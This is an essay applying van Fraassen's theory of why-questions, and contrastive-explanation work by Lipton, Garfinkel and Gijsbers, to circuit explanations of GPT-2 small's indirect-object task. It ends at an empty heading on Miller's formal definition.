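# Why-questions, contrast classes and relevance relations in explanations of neural networks

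## What does it mean to explain what a language model does?

The language model GPT-2 small continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text (the prompt) and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its numerical settings are learned from large amounts of text rather than chosen by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, examine and alter the numbers inside such networks to try to work out how they compute their outputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the Mary sentence one of the field's standard test cases in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they identified 26 components of GPT-2 small and argued that these are mainly responsible for choosing the right name. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit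 and have since reported circuits for comparing numbers, copying sequences and answering questions about a passage.

People usually offer a circuit as an explanation. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on standards for the field, good scientific explanations answer why-questions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory of explanation also starts from why-questions. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) applies his theory to machine learning, where the question becomes why a system gave one output rather than the others it could have given. For the Mary sentence, the obvious question is "Why Mary?", but that question is less specific than it seems.

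### Why Mary?

Suppose someone asks why GPT-2 small chose "Mary" and not "John". The sentence contains both names, but "John" appears twice, the second time near the end, so a model that merely repeated frequent or recent words would have chosen "John". An answer has to explain how GPT-2 small distinguishes the two names. Somewhere in the model, the repetition of "John" must count against choosing that name.

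Somebody else may ask why the model produced a name at all, when the sentence could have continued with "the", as in "John gave a drink to the dog". The answer would be whatever makes a person's name likely after "gave a drink to", and it would apply equally to Mary and John.

A person who compares models may instead ask why this model succeeds where a different one fails. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that researchers use to study such models, gives an informal argument that a very small model with a single layer could not do the task. It could learn to look back for names, but it would have trouble counting them, because a weight of 0.3 on each of two Johns adds up to the same total as 0.6 on one. With more layers, one part of the model can detect the repetition at the second "John" and a later part can use the result. Depth is therefore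 part of the answer, but it is a poor answer for the person who wanted to know about John, since GPT-2 small has the same number of layers whichever name it produces.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) took the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking", and measured how much each word of the prompt favoured "barking" over an alternative. The word that mattered was "dog" when the alternative was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking". When they named no alternative, the usual methods mostly picked out the last word, "from", which helps explain the "-ing" but little else.

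### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Mary" and "John" are one token each in GPT-2 small, which makes them convenient to study. The model produces text one token at a time. It scores every token in the vocabulary, a program selects one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that most current methods for finding circuits deal with the generation of one specific token. The "behaviour" in a circuit claim is therefore usually the choice of one token at one point in a text, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to explain.

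The raw score that the model gives a token is its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary, so that the results add up to one:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where z_t is the logit of token t and the sum runs over every token s. For a near-twin of the Mary prompt, in which John gives away a bottle of milk, TransformerLens lists these as the leading candidates:

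| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 70.07% |
| the | 15.38 | 4.67% |
| John | 15.35 | 4.54% |
| them | 15.25 | 4.11% |
| his | 14.84 | 2.73% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. Mary's logit exceeds John's by 2.74, so Mary is about 15 times as likely as John (e^2.74 ≈ 15). The gap between two logits is called the logit difference, and circuit researchers use it more often than any other score on the Mary sentence.

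"The" is very slightly more probable than "John" in the table, so if the runner-up decided what "Why Mary?" means, the question would be why the model produced a name instead of an article. Researchers have good reasons for choosing "John" as the alternative, but nothing in the model's output singles it out.

### Inside the model

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. It first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. This list is the starting value of a running total, called the residual stream, that the model keeps for each position in the text. The model has twelve layers, and each layer adds to these totals in two steps. First, each of twelve attention heads takes information from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. Then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes the total at each position separately and adds the result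 to it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed how simple this bookkeeping is. The residual stream does no processing of its own. At any point it is just the sum of the original list and everything that earlier components have added, and the heads within a layer work independently of one another. With 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, the stream at the last token of the Mary prompt ends up as

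final stream = starting list + 144 head outputs + 12 MLP outputs

and the model computes all the logits from that last total. Apart from a rescaling step, this computation is linear, so researchers can split the logit difference between Mary and John into one share per component. Some heads push towards Mary, others push towards John, and many do next to nothing either way.

Those shares cover only direct effects. A head in an early layer may favour neither name directly but still matter a great deal, because a later head uses what it wrote. To find such dependencies, researchers have to change part of the computation and see what else changes.

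### Circuits and the experiments behind them

We can picture the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) treats this as a causal graph, in which every component is a possible link between the prompt and the output. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers claim is responsible for some behaviour.

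The crudest way to test a component is ablation, which means removing its contribution and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. The simplest method is to set the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the output's usual average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes what varies between prompts and keeps what stays constant. Researchers can also replace the output with the one the component produces on a different input.

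Activation patching uses another input in this way. In an example from TransformerLens, the original prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The altered version is called the counterfactual prompt (many papers say "corrupted prompt"). The experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores its internal values, then runs it on the original prompt and overwrites the value at one chosen place with the stored one. Everything after that place is computed as normal. If the model now favours "John", the chosen place carried information that decides between the names.

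The tutorial does this for eight prompts in four such pairs, so that each prompt also serves as the counterfactual for its partner. Without a patch, the right name leads the wrong one by 3.55 logits on average. Overwriting the residual stream in the early layers, at the second occurrence of the repeated name, reverses this almost completely. That is trivial at the very bottom of the model, where swapping the stream amounts to swapping the word. The informative result comes higher up, where the effect shifts to the final token, "to", around layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0). This indicates that the model moves the information there shortly before using it. Researchers also copy values in the opposite direction, from the original run into the counterfactual one, to see what restores the original answer.

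*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations because it is more selective. An activation carries many pieces of information, and ablating it will disturb the output if any of them matters. Patching changes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they need to know how much of the behaviour it accounts for. In the standard test, called faithfulness, they ablate the rest of the model and compare the circuit's score with that of the whole model. If the full model had a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit alone reached 2.8, the circuit would recover 80% of it. *MechRL* (2026), on automated circuit discovery, instead compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the ablation, using a standard measure of distance between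 distributions. A circuit might do well on the logit difference but poorly on this comparison if it reproduced the gap between "Mary" and "John" perfectly but got the probability of "the" badly wrong.

### A claim without a question

The published claim is usually a short statement that these heads implement task T. Wang and colleagues describe "a circuit that we claim implements this functionality", which is to list the names in the sentence, discard the repeated one and output what remains. Later papers often call it just "the IOI circuit" (for indirect object identification). Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) criticise this shorthand in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* because it suggests that there is only one circuit to find.

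None of these formulas includes a why-question. A reader who wants to know why the model produced a name and not "the" could therefore mistake the circuit for the answer.

This section examines the thesis that the design of the experiment supplies the missing question. In the patch on the shopping prompts, both prompts introduce two people and call for a name in the same place, so the components that favour a name over "the" should have similar values in both runs, and swapping them should make little difference. The logit difference also excludes the effect of any component that raises both names equally, since the gap between the names stays the same. TransformerLens presents this as a merit of the method because it isolates the capability of interest, and for that purpose it is. But the experiment therefore bears on "Why Mary rather than John?" and provides almost no evidence about "Why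 a name?", although "Why Mary?" could mean either.

Other design choices settle other parts of the question. The set of prompts determines which sentences the claim is about, and the method of intervention determines what kind of answer is possible. An experimenter who only swaps attention heads will get an answer in terms of attention heads. Makou and colleagues use "circuit" as an operational term and say that what researchers find varies with how they define the graph, select its edges and measure faithfulness. If the thesis is right, two teams that report different circuits for the same behaviour need not disagree, because they may have answered different questions.

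It makes a practical difference when researchers begin with a why-question. A sceptic could say, with some justice, that this only renames the prompts, score and interventions that a careful paper already lists. But it affected how Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, which set out to explain mistakes that language models make on ordinary benchmarks. For each mistake, they asked why the model gave a particular wrong token a higher probability than a particular better one, so they had to specify the better one. Substituting it had to put the model back on course to a correct answer, and the wrong token's logit had to be higher by more than one, which means odds of more than about 2.7 to 1. Depending on the benchmark, they found pairs that met these conditions in only 17% to 41% of the failures they had collected.

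## What fixes the question that a "why" sentence asks?

Tan and colleagues had to name a better token that the model could have chosen before they could ask why it had made a mistake. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, argues that every why-question needs such alternatives, as well as a standard for what sort of fact would count as a reason. The sentence someone uses to ask the question often leaves both unstated.

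His main target was the philosopher Carl Hempel's account of explanation. Hempel held that an explanation gives good grounds for believing that an event happened, normally by deriving it from laws of nature and facts about the circumstances. Two kinds of case are difficult for this account. In the first, a flagpole casts a shadow. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length or the reverse, but only the height seems to explain the length. In the second, scientists refuse to explain something even though their theories cover it. Atomic physics gives the probability that a uranium atom will decay in the next hour, but if someone asks why this atom decayed just then and not a minute later, a physicist will reject the question.

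Van Fraassen thought both puzzles came from treating explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, ignoring the context in which someone wants the explanation. In his view, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions.

### Answers, presuppositions and corrections

He took his general account of questions largely from the logician Nuel Belnap, whose *Questions* (1969) discusses presuppositions and how questions can fail to arise. On this account, a question is an abstract thing that an interrogative sentence expresses, much as a declarative sentence expresses a proposition. The same sentence can express different questions on different occasions. For example, "Which one do you want?" is about apples if the speaker is carrying a basket of apples.

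A direct answer gives enough information to settle a question completely and no more. If someone asks whether you can get to Victoria both by ferry and by plane, "You can get to Victoria both by ferry and by plane" is a direct answer, and "Yes" is shorthand for it. Anything that a direct answer implies is a partial answer, for instance that you can get there by ferry. Anything that implies a direct answer is a complete answer, even if it adds more, for instance that the ferry ride is not to be missed. Direct answers can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses the example of who was President of the USA in 1978. Most theorists would count "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" as an answer, though not the correct one.

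A presupposition of a question is any proposition that all its direct answers imply. If someone asks a woman whether she wore the black hat or the white one yesterday, both direct answers imply that she wore at least one of the two. If she went bareheaded, neither answer is true, and she will presumably say "Neither". Van Fraassen calls a reply that denies a presupposition a "correction" or "corrective answer".

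She might also say "I did not wear the white one". This is not even a partial answer, because neither direct answer implies it. She could have worn one hat in the afternoon and the other in the evening. But the questioner presupposes that she wore at least one of them, so he can infer from her reply that she wore the black one. Her reply is complete relative to that presupposition, but it would mislead him if the presupposition were false.

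### Adam, the apple and the contrast class

The sentence "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can express at least three questions, depending on which word the speaker stresses. The speaker may want to know why Adam, rather than someone else, ate the apple, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the third question but a poor answer to the second, since any fruit would have satisfied his hunger.

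Sylvain Bromberger's earlier theory of why-questions could not tell these questions apart, because it gave them all the form "Why is it the case that P?", where P is the proposition that Adam ate the apple. Van Fraassen, who credits the point to unpublished work by Bengt Hannson, therefore added a set of alternatives to P, which he called the contrast class. Speakers rarely list the alternatives because the context usually makes them clear. When a chemist asks why a sample burned green, everyone understands that the alternatives are other colours.

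The contrast class deals with some of the confusion, but two people can agree on the alternatives and still want different kinds of reason. So he identified a why-question with three things together:

Q = (P_k, X, R)

P_k is the topic, the proposition whose truth the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class {P_1, P_2, …, P_k, …}, which includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact may serve as a reason. If the topic is that GPT-2 small continued the Mary sentence with "Mary", X could contain only that proposition and the proposition that it continued with "John", or it could contain one proposition for every token in the vocabulary. R might allow facts about attention heads, or facts about the model's training text.

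### What kind of reason?

One of van Fraassen's own examples comes from a power station. A short circuit sends a momentary current of a million amps through a horizontal conductor two metres long, with a mass of half a kilogram, and the conductor warps. The vertical part of the earth's magnetic field there is about 0.00005 tesla, so the force on the conductor is

0.00005 × 2 × 1,000,000 = 100 newtons

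This is enough to accelerate it at 200 metres per second squared, about twenty times the acceleration due to gravity.

The sentence "Why is the conductor warped?" can ask different questions, depending on the contrast and the kind of reason the questioner has in mind. She may be contrasting the conductor with another one that stayed straight, or its present shape with its earlier one. Even once the contrast is settled, she may want to know which events led to the warping, such as a human error or moisture condensing in a switch. If she already knows about those events, she may want to know what standing conditions allowed them to have this effect, and the answer should mention the magnetic field. Or she may have misunderstood the equipment and want to know what function the warped shape serves in the station. Similarly, someone who asks why the blood circulates through the body can be told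 truly that the heart pumps it through the arteries or that it brings oxygen to the tissues, but these replies answer different questions.

Van Fraassen adapts an example from Aristotle in which a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This reply can sound rude because it gives the wrong kind of reason. The father presumably wanted to hear that they were expecting company. But if the two of them were rewiring the house, and the father feared he had caused a short circuit that bypassed the switch, the son's reply would be right.

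The relevance relation R has to relate a possible reason to the topic and the contrast class together, because what is relevant can change with the alternatives. In the same conversation, people might want to know what circumstances led Adam to eat the apple rather than a pear (Eve offered him an apple) and what motives led him to eat it rather than refuse it.

Van Fraassen thought that why-questions would depend on context even for an omniscient being, so it would not simply have the complete explanation. Without particular interests, it would never have a why-question. If it did have interests, its advantage over us would be that it always had the information to answer its questions. Researchers who study GPT-2 small are in a slightly similar position, since they can record every number that the model computes for the Mary sentence. But they can't use those numbers to answer a why-question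 until someone specifies the alternatives and the kind of reason wanted.

### Direct answers to why-questions

A direct answer to a why-question has the form "P_k, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". The proposition A is the core of the answer, the part that people usually give when they just say "Because A". Van Fraassen's definition is that B is a direct answer to Q = (P_k, X, R) if there is some proposition A that bears the relation R to the pair (P_k, X), and

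B is true exactly if P_k is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true.

Under this definition, the word "because" signals only that the speaker is offering A as a reason of the kind requested. It doesn't assert that A caused the topic, or that the topic would have been false without A. Suppose the milkman's clatter woke a man at seven and he got up. If the question was about the events leading up to his getting out of bed, "because the milkman woke me" is a direct answer. If the question was about his motive, he might reply that he had no particular reason, and that he got up from force of habit after the milkman woke him. He mentions the milkman in both replies, but says "because" only in the first, where the milkman's noise is the kind of reason requested.

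The presuppositions follow from the definition, since a presupposition is whatever all the direct answers imply. Every direct answer to Q includes the topic, and every one includes the denial of all the other members of X. The cores differ from answer to answer, so no particular core is presupposed, but each answer implies that at least one relevant proposition is true. A why-question therefore presupposes that

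A why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that no other member of its contrast class is true, and that at least one true proposition bears the relevance relation R to the topic and contrast class.

Conversely, if all of these conditions hold, joining a relevant truth to the topic and the denials of the alternatives gives a true direct answer. So the question has a true direct answer exactly when these conditions hold.

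Each of these presuppositions can fail. If the conductor never warped, there is nothing to explain. It makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if they both have it. When the man who got up from habit says "No reason, really", he denies that he had a motive of the sort requested, which in Belnap's logic is a corrective answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory slightly differently. Its definition of a why-question requires the topic to be true and the alternatives false. Van Fraassen treats the truth of the topic as only a presupposition, which seems preferable here because a person who is wrong about the conductor has still asked a definite question, and a colleague can say what is wrong with it.

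### When does a question arise?

People ask why-questions against a background of theories and factual information that they already accept. Van Fraassen calls this background K. A question arises in a context if K implies that the topic is true and every other member of the contrast class is false, and K does not imply that any of the question's presuppositions is false.

In the general logic of questions, to say that a question arises had meant that all its presuppositions are true. For why-questions, one can hold without the other. Suppose the conductor warped a week before the short circuit, but everyone at the power station believes it warped during the short circuit. The question why it warped during the short circuit arises for the engineers, who might spend days on it, although no direct answer is true. Researchers can be in the same position when they assume something false about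 a network. Now suppose the conductor did warp during the short circuit, but nobody has noticed. The question does not arise for anyone at the station, even though its presuppositions may all be true.

K has to imply the topic, but it only has to leave open the possibility that there is a relevant truth. This seems right, because people often ask why something happened without knowing whether there is a reason of the kind they want.

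Van Fraassen uses the definition to explain why scientists reject some requests for explanation. A physicist who accepts atomic theory as complete believes that no earlier fact about a uranium atom favours its decaying at one moment over another. If the questioner wants such a fact, K implies that there is none, so the question does not arise. It could arise in another context. The Aristotelians asked Galileo's followers why a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, which was a reasonable question in Aristotelian physics but not in Galileo's. Chemists before Lavoisier explained the qualities of compounds, nineteenth-century chemists stopped thinking these needed explaining, and later chemists began to explain them again.

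A medical example is harder to classify. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and most of them never do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers do not, the answer can be that he had untreated syphilis. That does not explain why he has it and the other members of his country club do not, if they all had untreated syphilis too. According to *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016), the question does not arise when the contrast is with other syphilitics, because medical knowledge implies that it has no answer. But van Fraassen describes medicine as incomplete, with doctors hoping to find the answer some day. If doctors accept this, K leaves open whether there is an answer, so by van Fraassen's definition the question does arise, even though they cannot answer it yet.

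### Better and worse answers

A direct answer can be true and still be very poor. An account of events leading up to the warping could mention a witch's spell and still count as relevant, because relevance concerns only the kind of reason offered. Van Fraassen therefore added criteria for evaluating answers, though he said he had rather less confidence in them than in the rest of the theory.

The most obvious criterion is whether A is likely to be true. If K implies that A is false, the answer is rejected. Otherwise people can ask how probable A is given K, and compare that with how probable the cores of other possible answers are given K.

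We can also judge an answer by how far A favours the topic over its rivals. Van Fraassen mentions an earlier proposal by Hannson, on which an answer is good if, given A, the topic is more probable than the average member of the contrast class. This criterion is too weak. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone else, so by this criterion taking vitamin C would be a good explanation of a recovery even if it did nothing. We need to compare the probabilities before and after taking A into account.

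K already implies that the topic is true, so even before an answer is given, the topic has probability 1 relative to the whole of K, and no answer could favour it. The evaluation therefore has to use only a part of K, written K(Q), which contains general theory and some auxiliary facts but nothing that implies the topic. Van Fraassen admitted that he could not say much about how to choose this part, and thought that other theories of explanation had the same gap.

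Van Fraassen gives a schematic example in which A favours the topic but makes it less probable, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* glosses favouring as making the topic more probable. In the example there are a thousand possible outcomes, E1 to E1000, and the question is why E1 happened rather than any of the others.

| Outcome | Probability before the answer | Probability given the answer |
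|---|---|---|
| E1 (the topic) | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| Each of E2 to E10 | 0.099 | about 0.00091 |
| Each of E11 to E1000 | about 0.00001 | about 0.00091 |

Before the answer, E1 and the nine other leading candidates each have a probability of 0.099, and the other 990 candidates share the remaining 0.01. After the answer, E1 has a probability of 0.09, and its 999 rivals share the remaining 0.91 equally, at about 0.00091 each. E1's probability has fallen slightly, but its odds against its nearest rival have risen from 1:1 to about 99:1.

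The example does not fit van Fraassen's general remarks perfectly. He says an answer should raise the topic's minimum odds against any rival and reduce the number of rivals at those minimum odds. Here the minimum odds rise, but the number of rivals at the minimum also rises, from nine to all 999. E1's odds against each of the other 990 rivals, which were about 9,800:1, have fallen. He declined to propose a formula for combining the two factors, so presumably the large gain against the nine close rivals outweighs the rest. It is easy to agree with him about this case, but less clear what to conclude when the factors conflict more evenly.

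An answer is not good merely because it lowers the topic's probability. If a defoliant kills 90% of the poison ivy it touches, "because it was sprayed" is a bad answer to "why is this plant still alive?" The spraying is statistically relevant to the plant's survival, but it favours the alternative, that the plant is dead.

Finally, a good answer can make another one irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men. "Janet is a woman" therefore seems to favour her rejection over her admission. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Suppose that Janet applied in history. Once we know this, learning that she is a woman does not change the probability that the university rejected her. In symbols, with B for the topic, A for her being a woman and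 C for her applying in history:

Prob(B given C and A) = Prob(B given C)

When this holds, C screens off A from B, and "because she applied in history" is the more telling answer. Screening off counts against A only if C could itself be the core of an answer to the same question. If somebody wants to know what mechanical process led to an event, it does not matter that a quite different kind of fact screens off the process statistically.

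### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen thought the relevance relation must be why the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, and not the other way round. A typical questioner wants to know how something came about, and shadows do not produce poles. But relevance depends on context, so there should be a context in which the length of the shadow explains the height of the pole. He tried to provide one in a short story.

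A guest on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier de St. X, asks why a nearby tower must have such a long shadow, which has reached the terrace. The Chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year, and the length of the shadow follows from the tower's height and the position of the sun. That night a maid tells the guest that the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved madly. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high.

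In the Chevalier's version, the height of the tower explains the length of the shadow, while in the maid's version the shadow is supposed to explain the height. If this is right, the asymmetry in the flagpole example comes from the interests of the people asking, and nothing in nature, such as a direction from causes to effects, need account for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the obvious reply that the maid's explanation cites the Chevalier's desire for a shadow of a certain length, not the shadow itself. This seems correct, because the tower would have been just as high if the sky had been overcast ever since the builders finished and no shadow had fallen on the terrace. Van Fraassen says that the relevance changes in the story from one sort of efficient cause to another, the second being a person's desires. But the desire came before the tower and helped to bring it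 about, so the explanation still runs from cause to effect.

Cani defends the story as a reinterpretation of the problem, but concedes that it does not solve the problem as Hempel's critics raised it. The story shows that "Why is the tower so high?" can be a request for the builder's purpose, and that such an answer will mention the shadow, but not that a change of interests can turn an effect into an explanation of its cause. One can reject that stronger claim and still accept that a why-question has a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation, R. The question is then what limits there are on R, and Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that van Fraassen supplies none.

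## What does naming a contrast change in the answer?

If a why-question asks for causes, its contrast class already limits the answer, even if van Fraassen is too permissive about relevance. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel made an early case for this in 1981 with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a prison visitor, a priest, asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocery shops. His answer explains why someone who has already decided to rob something would choose a bank. It doesn't explain why Sutton robs at all, because honest people also know that banks hold money.

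The question "Why P?" doesn't specify an alternative to P. If P is robbing a bank, the alternatives include every way of not robbing one. Naming a foil, Q, narrows them to what Garfinkel called a "limited negation". The answer to "Why P rather than Q?" only has to explain what separates P from Q, so it can be much shorter.

### The Difference Condition

Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. This handles van Fraassen's flagpole directly, since a pole's height causes the length of its shadow and not the reverse. But any event has a great many causes, and most of them would make poor answers. Lipton's Difference Condition selects among them:

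To explain why P rather than Q, cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

The history of not-Q is the course of events in which Q failed to happen. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant there may blame the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government for not keeping enough food in reserve. Both are causes of the famine. The drought is a good answer if the peasant is comparing this year with other years, which had no drought. It is a poor answer for someone comparing India with countries that had the same drought but no famine. The lack of reserves may explain that difference.

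David Lewis had proposed a similar condition, on which we should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. His example was his own visit to Monash University in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. He also went because he wanted to be among good friends, but he had good friends in Oxford too, so that wish would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

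Lipton objected by supposing that both universities had invited Lewis. Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. It would fail the Difference Condition because Oxford's invitation is its counterpart. The condition therefore depends heavily on what counts as a counterpart. Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis is also an absence, but it is irrelevant. Lipton admitted that he had no principled way of deciding which absences count, although in practice it is usually clear.

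### Why the histories should be similar

The Difference Condition resembles a controlled experiment. John Stuart Mill's method of difference compares a case in which an effect occurs with a case in which it does not. If the two share every possible cause except one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, we can infer that it is a cause. Anything the two cases share cannot explain why the effect occurs in only one of them. Hilton (1991) makes the same point about the American decision to drop the atomic bomb. The United States would not have bombed Japan if the two countries had not been at war, but they are also at war in the alternative the questioner has in mind, so the war has no explanatory value.

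Lipton therefore held that a sensible contrastive question needs a topic and a foil with largely similar histories. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) quotes him as writing that if the histories have little in common, "we do not know where to begin". For example, if someone asks why there was a famine in India rather than in Luxembourg, the question gives little guidance about which difference to mention, because the countries differ in climate, wealth, population and much else.

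A well-chosen foil also makes the question more definite. In Lipton's view, someone who asks why an event happened often wants to know what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened. That question is too vague to answer when the event could have failed to happen in many ways. A foil specifies which other outcome to consider and holds fixed whatever the actual and alternative histories share, even if the questioner does not know what they share.

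Naming a contrast can make an answer more useful in practice. Suppose a car is belching black smoke, and its owner has a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. Many of the causes listed also cause the car to run normally, so removing one of them may stop the engine. An answer to "Why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is much more likely to identify the fault.

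The Difference Condition works best when there are two actual cases, such as two countries or two years. It is harder to apply to a single thermometer. The mercury rose rather than fell because the temperature went up, but there is no second thermometer whose history lacks a corresponding rise in temperature. "Why Mary rather than John?" has the same difficulty, because GPT-2 small runs once on the prompt and gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". There is no separate run that led to "John". Researchers can create one by running the model on another prompt that leads to "John", and Lipton would advise keeping the two prompts as similar as possible.

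### Is "rather than" just "and not"?

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that the contrastive question "Why P rather than Q?" means only "Why P and not Q?", so an answer has to explain both P and the absence of Q. If P rules out Q, whatever explains P also explains why Q did not happen, and the contrast class would be superfluous.

Changing the foil can turn a good answer into a bad one. Lipton imagines a race at high altitude in which Johnson beats Christie and Williams. If Johnson and Williams both run especially well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but it does not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. On Temple's analysis this should be impossible, because Johnson's victory ruled out a win by either rival, so any explanation of it would answer both questions equally well.

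In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) discusses the dispute using another of Lipton's examples. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see the play *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it does not seem to explain why he went to see *Jumpers*, since he might have stayed at home. John Carroll, who defends Temple's view, insists that it does. Gijsbers replies that a preference is only a ranking. Someone who dislikes contemporary plays but dislikes older ones even more has the same preference as Lipton. That preference would explain why this person chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but not why they went to the theatre at all.

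Gijsbers concludes that a contrastive question lets the person answering it assume that either P or Q happened. Temple could add this assumption to his analysis, but then an explanation of P would automatically explain the absence of Q, and there would no longer be two things to explain. A defender of Temple might still say that the question is an ordinary one asked on an assumption: given that Lipton went to one of the two plays, why *Jumpers*? This seems a fair paraphrase, but we still have to name the foil to state the assumption.

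Gijsbers also gives a rule for comparing the difficulty of such questions. Suppose one question has topic P and foil Q, and another has topic P′ and foil Q′. The first is no harder than the second exactly when

P′ implies P, and Q implies Q′.

A less specific topic or a more specific foil never makes the question harder to answer. He reads the plain "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?", which has the least specific foil possible. Choosing "John" is one way of not choosing "Mary", so a full explanation of why GPT-2 small chose "Mary" over every other token would also explain why it chose "Mary" over "John". An explanation of why it chose "Mary" over "John" may not explain why it didn't choose "the".

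Lipton thought that naming a foil could sometimes make a question harder. We might explain why Kate won an essay prize by saying that she wrote a good essay, but to explain why she won rather than Frank, we have to say that her essay was better than his. Gijsbers replies that if Frank may also have written a good essay, the quality of Kate's is relevant to her win but does not fully explain it, even when nobody mentions Frank. A question without a foil has more alternatives to rule out, so more information is relevant to it, but it is also harder to answer in full. A long list of components that contribute to "Mary" could therefore include many that have no bearing on the choice between "Mary" and "John".

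### Contrasts in the effect and in the cause

A cause can have alternatives as well. In Gijsbers's story, a sorcerer's apprentice means to drop a lump of silicon dioxide into a bowl of water, but he takes the wrong jar and drops in table salt that is under a dissolving spell. When he asks why the lump is dissolving, a wizard answers, "Because it is hexed salt." This is a good answer because silicon dioxide would not have dissolved. It would have been a bad answer if the apprentice had been choosing between hexed and ordinary salt, since ordinary salt dissolves too.

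In both versions of the story, the contrast in the effect is that the lump dissolved rather than staying whole. The contrast in the cause is hexed salt rather than silicon dioxide in one version and hexed salt rather than ordinary salt in the other. Gijsbers infers that a fully stated explanation has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". Christopher Hitchcock and Jonathan Schaffer have argued that causal claims themselves involve contrasts. On Schaffer's account, causation relates a cause, an alternative to the cause, an effect and an alternative to the effect.

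The two contrasts are easy to confuse because people use the word "counterfactual" for both. Miller reserves "foil" for the other outcome and "counterfactual" for a hypothetical case in which the cause did not occur. In the Mary sentence, the logit difference specifies the contrast in the effect, which is that the model favours "Mary" rather than "John". The counterfactual prompt specifies the contrast in the cause, which might be that the second occurrence of "John" is there rather than a second "Mary". Researchers can vary either contrast separately. They could replace the second "John" with "Anna" and still compare the scores of "Mary" and "John", or they could keep the altered prompt and compare "Mary" with "the".

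"Rather than" can also compare two separate cases, which Gijsbers calls a contrast of parallels. An example is "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?", where only Smith had untreated syphilis. Smith getting paresis did not rule out Jones getting it too. Gijsbers splits this into two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and why Jones did not get it rather than getting it. The two questions have the same possible outcomes, though a different one occurred in each case, and one generalisation about syphilis answers both.

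Lipton treats this as a single contrastive question in which Jones stands in for a healthy Smith. We can't observe how Smith's past would have differed if he had stayed well, so we look at someone similar who did. Lipton's and Gijsbers's accounts are compatible in practice, but Gijsbers's distinction is useful for experiments on neural networks. If GPT-2 small favours "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, both results actually occurred, so why they differ is a question about parallels. Why the model favoured "Mary" rather than "John" on the first prompt is a different question, though the comparison may be good evidence for answering it.

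### Miller's formal definition

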